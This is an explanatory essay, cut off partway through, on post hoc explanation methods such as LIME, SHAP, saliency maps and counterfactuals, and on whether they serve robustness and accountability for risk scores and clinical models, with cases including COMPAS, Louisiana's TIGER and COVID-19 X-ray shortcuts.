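# Explaining black-box models in criminal justice and health care: the case from robustness and accountability, and the objections

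## What is a black-box model, and what is a post hoc explanation?

A black-box model is a predictive model whose workings people cannot follow. Courts, prisons and hospitals use such models. A judge may see a score for the chance that a defendant will reoffend, and a radiologist may see an estimate of the chance that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. Neither can check how the model produced the number, so researchers have developed methods to explain it afterwards. A post hoc explanation is one that a separate method generates after the model has been trained, without changing the model.

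People who favour these explanations in criminal justice and health care argue mainly from robustness and accountability. The robustness argument is that an explanation may reveal that a model would fail on new cases or that someone could fool it. The accountability argument is that an institution that can explain a decision can answer for it to the person affected and to whoever reviews it. Critics reply that the explanations are often inaccurate, that people misread them, and that simpler models or direct tests would serve the same purposes better. It is hard to judge this dispute without knowing what the methods compute, and most of them are easy to work through by hand on a small enough example.

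### Too complex, or kept secret

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a black-box model as one whose calculation is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or kept secret by its owner. Some models are both too complicated and secret.

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is the usual example of a secret model. It is a commercial tool that scores people in the US justice system on their risk of reoffending. Its owner, equivant, describes it in the *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019) as part of a software suite with modules for pretrial, jail, probation, prison and parole work. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, challenged his sentence because the court had relied partly on a COMPAS report that rated him high risk. The developer would not disclose the algorithm because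 he considered it a trade secret, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). The state's Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in 2016 and allowed judges to consider the scores within limits. The tool is still in use, and *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* is a recent study of how well it predicts at a New Mexico jail.

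A secret model can still be simple. Equivant's published formula for the COMPAS violence score is a weighted sum of five inputs: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, vocational and educational record, and history of noncompliance. The formula omits the weights. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker had to use public data to try to work out what COMPAS computes. The number of inputs is also disputed. Rudin puts it at more than 130. Replying to another paper that had counted 137, equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says that most of those items concern a person's needs and are not used in the risk score.

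A neural network that reads chest X-rays is a black box because of its complexity, even if its owner publishes every number in it. The network takes in the brightness of each pixel, passes these values through many layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps, and returns a probability. Even very small networks are hard to follow. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) built one with 941 weights to predict law students' first-year grades from three inputs. Networks that read images can have millions of weights.

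So disclosure would make a secret model understandable if its calculation turned out to be simple, but would do little to explain the X-ray network. Post hoc methods apply to both, because many only require running the model on chosen inputs and recording the outputs. The owner can therefore provide explanations without disclosing the model. Bordt, Finck and colleagues acknowledge this advantage in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), though they argue against relying on such explanations in law.

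### Models that people can read

The alternative to explaining a black box is an inherently interpretable model, one simple or constrained enough that a person can follow its actual calculation. One example from Rudin predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or have more than three prior offences. Otherwise, it predicts no arrest. An algorithm found these rules in data, but a defendant can apply them by hand, so the model needs no separate explanation. Rudin reports that the rules predict about as accurately as COMPAS, and argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on such models.

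The difference between an interpretable model and a black box is a matter of degree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines interpretability as the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. A weighted sum of five inputs is easy to read, but *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) observes that most readers cannot understand one with thousands of inputs, even though they can inspect every weight.

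Explanations can also be local, covering one output, or global, covering the whole model. A judge considering one defendant's score needs a local explanation, while a corrections department choosing a tool needs a global one, because it has to know how the tool behaves across everyone it will assess. Most post hoc methods are local because, as Bordt and colleagues note, there is no general way to summarise everything a complex model does. A local explanation does not necessarily apply to other people. An input may matter a great deal across the population but make no difference to a particular defendant's score, or the reverse. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest explaining several representative cases as a partial substitute for a global explanation.

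An invented risk score will serve for comparing the methods:

score = 10 + 20a + 10p + 30ap

Here *a* is 1 if the person is under 25 and 0 otherwise, and *p* is 1 if the person has three or more prior arrests and 0 otherwise. A person of 25 or older with fewer than three arrests scores 10. A person who is only under 25 scores 30, one who only has three or more arrests scores 20, and one who meets both conditions scores 70. The last term is an interaction, which adds 30 points when both conditions hold, on top of what each adds separately. The formula is not a black box, so the reader can check each explanation against it.

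### LIME

A feature attribution gives each of a model's inputs, called features, a number for its share in one output. The best-known methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP, described below. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME on the idea that a complicated model may behave roughly like a simple one for inputs close to a single case. LIME works in five steps.

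1. Describe the case as a list of parts that are either present or absent. For a text the parts are words. For an X-ray they would be patches of neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many variants of the case by switching parts off at random. A patch that is off turns grey.
3. Run the black box on every variant and record its output.
4. Give each variant a weight that shrinks quickly as the variant gets further from the original.
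5. Fit a linear model, meaning a plain weighted sum, to the recorded outputs, using only a handful of the parts.

The last step fits the linear model by minimising the sum, over all variants, of weight × (black box's output − linear model's output)². The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

The young person with many arrests has only four variants. Suppose each appears once and the weight halves with every fact that is switched off, which gives weights of 1, ½, ½ and ¼. The best linear fit assigns 40 points to age and 30 to prior arrests. If all four variants count equally, it assigns 35 and 25. Both fits are valid. A weighted sum can't represent the interaction, so the fit has to spread the interaction's 30 points, and the weights determine how. With unequal weights, the fitted formula gives this person about 67 instead of 70.

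Ribeiro and colleagues accept that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They recommend measuring how well the linear model fits and showing the user the result. The method's running time varies widely. With 5,000 variants, explaining one output of a large collection of decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, and explaining one output of an image network took about ten minutes.

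### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the rule through a company whose daily profit depends on which employees turn up. If the staff arrive one at a time, an employee's fair share is the rise in profit when that employee walks in, averaged over every possible order of arrival. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the employees and its output as the profit.

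The calculation requires a definition of "absent", because most models cannot run with an input missing. The simplest choice is to take the missing value from a reference person. Here, the reference person is 25 or over, has fewer than three arrests, and scores 10. Changing both age and arrests to match the young person with many arrests raises the score by 60 points, and the two changes can be made in either order.

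| Order of adding the facts | Score along the way | Credit to age | Credit to prior arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, then arrests | 10 → 30 → 70 | 20 | 40 |
| Arrests, then age | 10 → 20 → 70 | 50 | 10 |
| Average | | 35 | 25 |

SHAP therefore assigns 35 points to age and 25 to prior arrests, which add up to the 60-point rise. Each input gets the points it adds alone (20 and 10) plus half of the 30-point interaction. These shares do not show how the score would change if one fact were different. The score would have been 50 points lower, not 35, if this person had been 25 or over, and 40 points lower, not 25, with fewer than three prior arrests.

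Lundberg and Lee defend the rule by showing that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of shares, only this one meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the output, an absent input must get nothing, and an input's share must never shrink when the model changes so that the input contributes more. The rule is unique only once "absent" is defined, and it can be defined in several ways. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the version in the table Baseline Shapley and show that different versions can give very different results for the same model and person.

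The toy score shows how much the choice of reference matters. If the reference is a person under 25 with few arrests, age receives 0 and prior arrests 40, because the reference and the person being scored are both under 25. Lundberg and Lee's version averages over the data instead of using a single reference person. If a fifth of the population is under 25, a quarter has three or more arrests, and the two facts are unrelated, the average score is 18, and the remaining 52 points divide into 31 for age and 21 for arrests. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the reference is a person whose inputs are all zero. Recording sex as "male = 1" instead of "male = 0" then changes the credit for being male from 0 to −10, although the two models are equivalent. In its discussion of zero, mean and median references, the 2026 paper *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (XAI means explainable AI) concludes that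 a neutral reference point rarely exists for data in tables.

When inputs are correlated, it matters whether the values that stand in for a missing input come from everyone in the data or only from people who share the characteristics that are still present. The second option keeps the combinations realistic, but Chen and colleagues warn that it spreads credit across correlated inputs even when the model does not use all of them. The number of combinations doubles with each extra input and passes a million at twenty, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample or uses the structure of a particular type of model.

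### Saliency maps

For images, a feature attribution is usually a saliency map, a heat map over the pixels. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed their maps from the gradient. For each pixel, the gradient is the rate at which the score for a class, such as "pneumonia", would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. Training a neural network already uses backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers to find how the output depends on each weight. Running the same procedure back to the pixels gives every pixel's gradient in one pass. For a grey-scale image such as an X-ray, the map shows the size of each gradient but not its sign.

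In a bright area of the map, a small change to the image would move the score a lot. The map omits the gradient's sign, so the radiologist cannot tell from it whether brightening those pixels would raise or lower the probability of pneumonia. Rudin objects that such a map shows a location but not what the network does with the information there. The gradient also describes only tiny changes. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) note in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that it may be a poor guide to larger ones, such as removing a whole shadow from the lung.

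### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs that would have changed the output, without assigning shares to the inputs. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. If a toy score above 50 counts as high risk, the young person with many arrests has two counterfactuals. The score would have been 30 with fewer than three arrests, or 20 if the person had been 25 or older. Both are true, but neither is much use as advice, since nobody can undo an arrest or choose their age.

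With two yes-or-no inputs it is enough to try every combination. For larger models Wachter and colleagues turn the search into a minimisation. Write *x* for the person's real inputs, *x′* for the altered ones, *f* for the model and *y′* for the desired output. The search looks for the *x′* that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the model's output for the altered inputs is far from the desired output, and the second measures how far the altered inputs are from the real ones. An optimiser adjusts *x′* while the model stays fixed, and λ increases in steps until the output is close enough to the desired one. Repeating the search from different random starting points can produce several counterfactuals for the same person.

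The results depend heavily on how *d* measures distance. Wachter and colleagues prefer to divide each input's change by how widely that input varies in the data, then add up the results, which tends to leave most inputs unchanged. When they tried an ordinary squared distance on their law-school network, the arithmetic was always correct, but the altered inputs described people who could not exist. The data recorded race as 0 or 1, and the search proposed values such as 0.3 and −0.4. After they restricted race to 0 or 1, it proposed a college grade average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another.

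### Faithfulness, shortcuts and adversarial examples

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, regardless of how plausible it sounds. An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still misdescribe how the model calculates them. Rudin imagines a recidivism model that uses age and criminal history but never receives a person's race. Because race is correlated with both inputs in the data, a second model could reproduce most of the predictions from race, and would yield the false explanation that a person is high risk because they are black. LIME is designed for a narrower kind of faithfulness, which is agreement with the model's outputs on inputs close to a single case.

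A faithful explanation can still describe a bad model, such as one that relies on a shortcut. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task, and fails elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a watermark on an X-ray as an example. If one hospital stamps its films and also treats the sickest patients, a network can score well by detecting the stamp, but it will then make mistakes at a hospital that doesn't stamp its films.

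An adversarial example is an input to which someone has made a small, deliberate change so that a model gets it wrong. A change to an image may be almost invisible to a person and still make the model assign the image to a completely different class. Wachter and colleagues point out that, with the right measure of distance, finding the smallest such change is the same computation as finding a counterfactual. The two differ mainly in whether the altered input describes something real, as a higher income does, whereas imperceptible noise across an X-ray corresponds to no change in the patient.

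### Three meanings of "adversarial" and "robust"

Writers on this subject use both "robustness" and "accountability" in quite different senses. "Robustness" most often refers to how a model handles altered inputs. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep its answer when someone alters the inputs in order to change it. This is narrower than general reliability, because a network can withstand deliberate tampering and still fail at a new hospital if it learned a shortcut.

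Robustness can also refer to explanation stability, which means that similar cases, or repeated runs on the same case, receive similar explanations. LIME draws its variants at random, so two runs on the same defendant can produce different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this uncertainty. Explanations can also be manipulated deliberately. Sarpong and Commey cite experiments in which manipulation produced almost any attribution map while barely changing the prediction.

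In legal and policy writing, "adversarial" often describes people. Bordt and colleagues call a context cooperative when everyone involved wants the same thing from an explanation, as when a company and its doctors work together on a tool for detecting skin cancer. They call it adversarial when the interests of the explanation's giver and receiver conflict, and their examples include bail and sentencing. The giver can influence the explanation without tampering with the model or its inputs, because the explanation method itself involves choices. For example, a vendor who wanted to play down the role of age in the toy score could pick a reference person under 25. The credit to age would then drop from 35 points to 0, while the defendant's score stayed at 70.

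## Why are explanations sought in criminal justice and health care?

The vendor, the defendant and most others who ask for an explanation want different things from it. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) observe in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* that engineers usually want to see a model's inner workings to debug it, whereas clinicians care whether its output makes clinical sense. Courts, prisons and regulators have further purposes.

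| Who asks | What they want to find out | What they can do with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Which inputs the model relies on, and whether any of them is a shortcut | Change the data or the model |
| Clinicians, judges and parole boards | Whether the output reflects what they know about this person | Follow the output or overrule it |
| Patients | Why the model points to a diagnosis or treatment | Consent, refuse or seek a second opinion |
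| Defendants and prisoners | Which facts produced the score, and whether those facts are correct | Correct the record or challenge the decision |
| Regulators and auditors | How the model behaves across everyone it assesses | Approve, restrict or withdraw it |

Clinicians have reason to ask for explanations because they remain responsible for the patient. Abgrall et al. compare an explanation to a colleague's second opinion, and cite a survey in which 71% of intensive-care professionals disagreed that AI could be used reliably in their decisions or were unsure. They also describe a system that gives early warnings of sepsis and acute kidney injury and lists the factors behind each warning, so the doctor can concentrate on those that treatment can change.

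Prison staff are in a similar position. Fleming and Broaddus, writing for the trade site Corrections1, point out that staff have always had to justify discretionary decisions, such as placing someone in a more restrictive unit. When a colleague recommended the placement, staff could ask why. Many AI tools don't fully explain how they reached a recommendation, but staff still have to defend the decision.

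### How the two fields differ

In a hospital, a missed pneumonia and a false alarm both harm the patient, who goes untreated in the first case and may be given needless drugs in the second. In criminal justice, the two kinds of mistake harm different people. A risk score that is too high can keep someone in prison, while one that is too low can lead to the release of someone who goes on to harm another person. Officials are also more likely to hear about scores that were too low, because a crime by a released prisoner makes the news.

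Hospitals often learn whether a model was right from a biopsy or from how the patient fares, but treatment can make it impossible to tell. The Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial tool, uses the shape of the pulse wave in an artery to forecast drops in blood pressure during surgery. If the anaesthetist treats the patient after a warning and the pressure holds, nobody can tell whether it would have dropped without treatment. Courts and prisons have this problem with everyone they detain, because a person in a cell cannot show that they would have stayed out of trouble if released.

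A 2024 Louisiana law bars prisoners from parole unless a scoring system called TIGER rates them low risk. ProPublica and Verite News reported the case of Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair. Two months before his parole hearing, officials wrote to tell him that his moderate score had made him ineligible. Alonzo Allen, who had the same score and a similar criminal history, had his hearing in 2021, when the board still had discretion. A board member asked him whether the score might be wrong, he said it was, and the board released him. He has since worked as a truck driver and spent nearly four years on parole without a violation.

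The board released Allen, which gave him a chance to do well that Alexander has not had. Even so, Allen's record does not prove that his score was wrong. A score of this kind describes a group, so it may correctly predict that 40 people in 100 will reoffend without identifying which 40. The outcome data are also flawed because they usually record arrests or convictions, not offences. Megan Stevenson, an economist whom ProPublica interviewed, noted that black and white Americans use illegal drugs at about the same rate but that police arrest black people for it more often.

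In the terms that Bordt and colleagues use, most medical care is also cooperative, since doctor and patient both want the right diagnosis, while most criminal justice is adversarial. But an insurer deciding whether to pay for a treatment may have a financial interest in refusing, and a prison counsellor may use a risk score to find a prisoner the right class. TIGER's creators designed it for cooperative use, matching prisoners with counselling and training, but the legislature later made it a bar to parole.

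Abgrall and colleagues cite a study in which members of the public put accuracy ahead of explainability in medical scenarios such as stroke diagnosis, but valued explainability more in scenarios such as criminal justice. Some clinicians doubt that they need explanations at all, since they prescribe paracetamol without fully understanding how it works and often cannot explain their own intuitions about whom to admit to intensive care.

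### The COMPAS controversy

The best-known dispute over a risk score began in May 2016, when *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) accused COMPAS of bias against black people. The ProPublica reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. One was Brisha Borden, a black 18-year-old who, with a friend, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter worth $80 in total. COMPAS rated Borden high risk, but gave a low score to Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old shoplifter with earlier convictions for armed robbery. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for burglary.

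The statistics showed the same pattern. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants low risk.

Northpointe, as equivant was then called, replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates, so a given score meant the same thing for both groups. The two findings can both be true if the groups have different rates of recorded reoffending, as they did in Broward County.

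| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Later arrested | 50 | 30 |
| Rated high risk | 60 | 30 |
| Rated high risk and later arrested | 40 | 20 |
| Share of high-risk ratings that came true | 40 of 60 (67%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Share of people with no later arrest who were rated high risk | 20 of 50 (40%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, but people in Group A who are not later arrested are almost three times as likely to receive one as their counterparts in the other group. Whether that is unfair depends on which of the two rates should be equal, and knowing the formula would not settle that. Both sides based their calculations only on scores and later arrests.

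The secrecy of the formula mattered more for a related claim, that black defendants scored higher than white defendants of the same age with a similar record. Angwin and colleagues inferred this from a statistical model they fitted to the scores. Rudin, Wang and Coker objected that the model used a simple relation between age and score that COMPAS does not appear to follow, which undermined the inference. Both groups were reconstructing a calculation that the company could have published. Two months after the investigation appeared, Wisconsin's Supreme Court decided State v. Loomis, and COMPAS became the standard example in arguments for explaining models.

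### Glenn Rodriguez

Also in 2016, the New York parole board denied parole to Glenn Rodriguez, who had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation but whom COMPAS had rated high risk. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described the case in *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017). Rodriguez discovered that one of the inputs to his score was wrong. Because the company kept the weights secret, he could not show how much the error had raised his score or persuade anyone to correct it. In January 2017 he returned to the board with the same score and successfully argued for release despite it. He left prison that May.

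Rodriguez's case concerns secrecy and data entry more than complexity, though people often cite it as an argument for explaining complex models. Someone had entered a false answer, and even a simple model would have produced a wrong score from it. In the toy score from the previous section, wrongly recording three or more prior arrests for a person under 25 raises the result from 30 to 70, which anyone with the formula can work out in a minute. Rodriguez needed the weights, or at least a second run of the model with the corrected answer.

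People can do such a check with some risk tools. Slides for the New Mexico Legislature contrast COMPAS with the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool that adds up points for nine factors, using weights that its owner publishes. A defendant who finds a mistake in one factor can recalculate the total. Pennsylvania's prisons also use a points system, but the state has redacted the formula. The *Analysis of the Pennsylvania Additive Classification Tool* (2021) had to reconstruct it statistically, and notes that the redaction is one reason few such analyses exist.

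Data errors like the one Rodriguez found are not unusual. Garrett and Rudin (2024) call criminal justice data "notoriously error prone" and add that it may reflect existing racial and socioeconomic disparities. An explanation can help with data errors if it lists the model's input values, because the affected person is often the only one who knows that a value is false.

### Present use and present demands

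Prisons continue to adopt predictive tools. In December 2026 Michigan began a trial of a new system for assigning prisoners to security levels, which affect how freely they can move and which classes they can attend. According to Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, the state expects to predict violence about 30% more accurately, but did not explain in its announcement how it had calculated the figure. Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026) describes the goal as a 30% cut in the risk of violence. These are different claims, since a prison can predict violence more accurately without reducing it.

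Michigan's announcement also left out what information the system uses, whether staff can override it and how the state will check for bias. It did not describe the tool as AI, although Recidiviz, the nonprofit that supplies it, says its wider platform uses AI. A prisoner in the trial therefore cannot tell from the announcement whether the model is complex, secret or both.

Governments do not always know which AI systems they use. In June 2026 California reported having six high-risk systems, after reporting none a year earlier, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). An auditor can only ask for an explanation of a system that has been reported.

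Disclosure is therefore a large part of what reformers want. The Law Commission of Ontario published its final report, *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026), in October, after consultations that heard from more than 1,400 people, according to CBA National Magazine's *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (2026). The report's 29 recommendations include a public registry of AI systems and a dedicated supervisory body. *Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice* (So, 2026) reports that the commission also wants compulsory impact assessments, continuous auditing and more money for legal aid lawyers who face AI evidence. The commission noted that no Canadian government had yet enacted laws or regulations on the use of AI by police or criminal courts. Most of these measures would help people find out that a system exists, test it and pay for a lawyer. They do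 not depend on any particular method of explaining an individual output.

In the United States, the Council on Criminal Justice, a policy organisation, has an AI task force chaired by Nathan Hecht, a former chief justice of Texas. Its members come closer to asking for explanations as such. *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026), their guide for agencies considering a tool, advises treating a system as higher risk if people find it hard to interpret, because errors may be harder to detect. The guide would also prohibit a system that impairs a person's right to contest a decision, unless the agency can fix the problem. An appendix, *System Complexity and Interpretability Assessment* (2026), counts a system as more transparent if its operators can explain how and why it produced a specific output.

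In September 2026 the task force applied this guide to three hypothetical cases, which Roberts (2026) introduces in *Critical Case Studies*. One concerns police officers who draft reports with AI, another concerns public defenders who use general-purpose AI tools, and the third concerns AI in prison classification, which Michigan is trying out. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix D* (2026) lists a loss of transparency or contestability in prison classification as a factor that may increase risk. It also allows that AI could make a prison's decisions easier to audit. Staff judgements can be opaque too, so the task force compares each tool with current practice.

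The research organisation RAND prepared a related study for the task force. Warren, Ballard and Anderson (2026), in *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, find that judges often treat algorithmic recommendations as advice. They recommend that courts disclose when AI has informed a decision, and that defence lawyers have full access to the tools and the reasoning behind the decision.

Abgrall and colleagues propose a short fact sheet for each model used in hospitals. It would show clinicians what the model is for, which patients the training data came from, how accurate the model is and how it compares with simpler models. The sheet would also cover the main variables and how clearly the model's outputs can be explained, but much of it would concern testing and maintenance.

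### The robustness argument

The case for explanations on grounds of robustness has four premises.

1. A model may rely on evidence that will fail on new cases, or that someone can manipulate.
2. An explanation shows which evidence the model relies on.
3. A person who knows the field can recognise that some of this evidence is wrong.
4. Someone then corrects the fault, or disregards the output.

If all four hold, explanations should prevent some of the harm from faulty models. Abgrall and colleagues give an example from intensive care. A model predicted deaths in hospital from a very large set of patient records, and closer study showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor. The priest comes because the patient is dying, so the visit is a shortcut, and at a hospital where priests visit everyone the model might predict far too many deaths. An intensive-care doctor who saw the visit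 near the top of a list of influential inputs could spot the problem, and the developers could remove that input and retrain the model. A more famous example is a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk.

Explanations can also help courts guard against manipulation. If a questionnaire score depends heavily on whether a defendant claims to have a job, defendants have a reason to claim one even if they don't. If an explanation revealed this dependence, the court would know to verify the answer.

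The fourth premise covers two remedies. A developer can change the model for every future patient, while a doctor or judge who sees a bad explanation can only set aside one output. The doctor also has to notice the problem during ordinary work, without the developer's time to study it.

### The accountability argument

The accountability argument starts from what institutions owe to the people they decide about.

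1. An institution that makes a serious decision about a person owes that person reasons.
2. A black-box model gives an output without reasons.
3. A post hoc explanation supplies the missing reasons.
4. The affected person can test those reasons, and have the decision reversed if they are wrong.

The CCC Blog's *National Institute of Justice RFI Response* (2024), a submission from computing researchers to the US Justice Department's research agency, argues that a person who is detained "deserves a full explanation". In the Santa Fe Institute's *Can courts safeguard fairness in an AI age*, computer scientist Cristopher Moore similarly says that people who use an AI should always be ready to explain its recommendation and to question how it was produced.

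Calvin Alexander's experience illustrates the second premise. He learned his risk category but not how the state had arrived at it. "We have no idea of how they come up with these scores," he told reporters. An explanation might have told him that earlier parole violations had raised his score, as they generally did under TIGER. He could then have checked the record of those violations for errors. But he could not have changed the violations, and the law gave the parole board no discretion to weigh them against his conduct in prison. The fourth premise therefore requires a procedure for challenging the decision as well as an explanation.

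Explanations have to meet different standards for robustness and accountability. A developer who examines a thousand explanations and finds one serious shortcut has made the model safer, even if many of the others were poor. But a prisoner receives only one explanation of one decision, and if it is wrong, accurate explanations given to other prisoners don't help him.

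## Can an explanation show that a model relies on the wrong evidence?

People who argue that explanations reveal shortcuts usually cite three medical cases: the asthma and priest's-visit models from the previous section, and networks that detected COVID-19 partly from markings on the X-ray. In all three, researchers found the fault before the model could harm a patient. They used post hoc explanations to find it only in the COVID-19 case, where they also had other evidence.

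### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US research project from the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The project also trained a less accurate model made of readable rules. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

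Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was effective. But a hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that produced it. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the pattern, and chose to use logistic regression on patients instead. The logistic regression model had learned it too, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

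The warning about asthma came from an interpretable model trained on the same data as the neural networks. Nobody had explained the networks themselves, so their reliance on the same pattern was inferred. Caruana and colleagues write that they could have repaired the networks' treatment of asthma, but rejected the networks because of the risk of similar patterns that nobody had noticed.

There were such patterns. For the 2015 paper, they fitted a newer kind of readable model to data on 14,199 of the patients. It adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few terms for pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The model showed the asthma pattern again, and also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds heart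 disease to the list and says the rules from the 1990s had missed both chest pain and heart disease. A readable model can therefore reveal a problem in a black box only where both have learned the same pattern.

Testing the networks on new patients would probably not have exposed the problem either. Asthmatic patients at another hospital would also have gone to intensive care, so the networks would have correctly predicted that they would survive. The pattern is wrong only for deciding whom to admit, and Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for future treatment would want the model to use it.

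Any doctor can see that asthma should not protect people from pneumonia, but other misleading evidence looks normal. Few judges would be surprised if an explanation showed that a reoffending score depended heavily on prior arrests, so most would not notice the problem if the arrests partly reflected where police patrol.

### The priest's visit

The model that used the priest's visit comes from *Dynamic survival prediction in intensive care units from heterogeneous time series* (Deasy, Liò and Ercole, 2020). Deasy and colleagues trained it on more than 21,000 intensive-care stays and deliberately kept everything on record, nearly 5,000 kinds of event. For each hour, the model multiplies the events by learned weights, averages them and passes the result to a neural network that follows the patient over time. Ranking the events by weight shows which ones the model prioritises. Deasy and colleagues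 found that the priest's visit, a recorded instruction about resuscitation and the transfer of consent to a relative were all highly indicative of death.

The ranking comes from weights that the model itself uses, so it is not a post hoc explanation. But it covers only the first step of the calculation, and the network that follows is still a black box. Some of the rankings were also puzzling. For one dying patient, the model gave priority to a note that the patient had no known drug allergies, and Deasy and colleagues could not tell why.

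They suggest that a clinician could ignore obvious giveaways and consider the next most important events. But ignoring an item on the list doesn't remove its effect on the prediction. If a priest's visit has raised a patient's predicted risk from 30% to 60%, the screen still shows 60%, and the doctor can't tell that it would otherwise have shown 30%. The test and training patients came from the same database, so the study does not show how much accuracy the model would lose at another hospital.

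### COVID-19 and the letters on the X-ray

Early in the pandemic, several groups published networks that appeared to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays taken from journal articles and websites, and the negative ones from a collection of 112,120 at a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicts the disease perfectly. According to their department, the Allen School (2021) at the University of Washington, this made the team suspect a problem before they looked inside the models.

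The team first tested the networks on external data, X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, and found that the networks lost half of their predictive performance. The test didn't reveal the cause, so the team made saliency maps. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows that appeared only in the collection of positive X-rays, and the edges of the image. The team then trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and vice versa. It changed the lungs, as the disease would, but often added or removed the letters too.

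Finally, they edited the images by hand, swapping the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose roughly a million-fold for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had a much smaller effect. The swap confirmed the cause that the maps and generated images had suggested for the fault detected by the external test.

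DeGrave and colleagues argue that an external test alone is not enough, because some shortcuts work at more than one hospital. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex on X-rays from new hospitals. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a model could pass the external test partly by recognising men. Many developers also have no data from a second hospital. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes that test data often contain the same shortcuts as the training data, which keeps measured accuracy high. It also notes that audits using explanations have repeatedly uncovered faults in models that seemed accurate.

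Without an experiment like the letter swap, though, a map can be hard to interpret. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, the maps highlighted the lower lungs but also breathing tubes, heart-monitor wires and annotations. The paper says only that the tubes, wires and annotations may be shortcuts.

### Planted shortcuts

A success story can't show how many shortcuts the explanations missed, because nobody knows everything that the model learned. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting the shortcuts themselves. They used knee X-rays, photographs of dogs, and hand X-rays, from which a network estimates how far a child's bones have developed. In each set, they altered the training images of one class, such as the hands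 of children who had not reached puberty. Depending on the experiment, they added a hospital tag reading "MGH", added vertical stripes, or blurred the background.

To check whether a model relied on the shortcut, the researchers added the same signal to images that the model had placed in other classes. They counted it as reliant if it then moved more than 85% of these images to the altered class. For the normal models used as a comparison, the figure had to be under 10%.

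They then tested four kinds of saliency map and two other methods. One, TCAV, measures how strongly a model's output responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. The other ranks the training images by their influence on an output.

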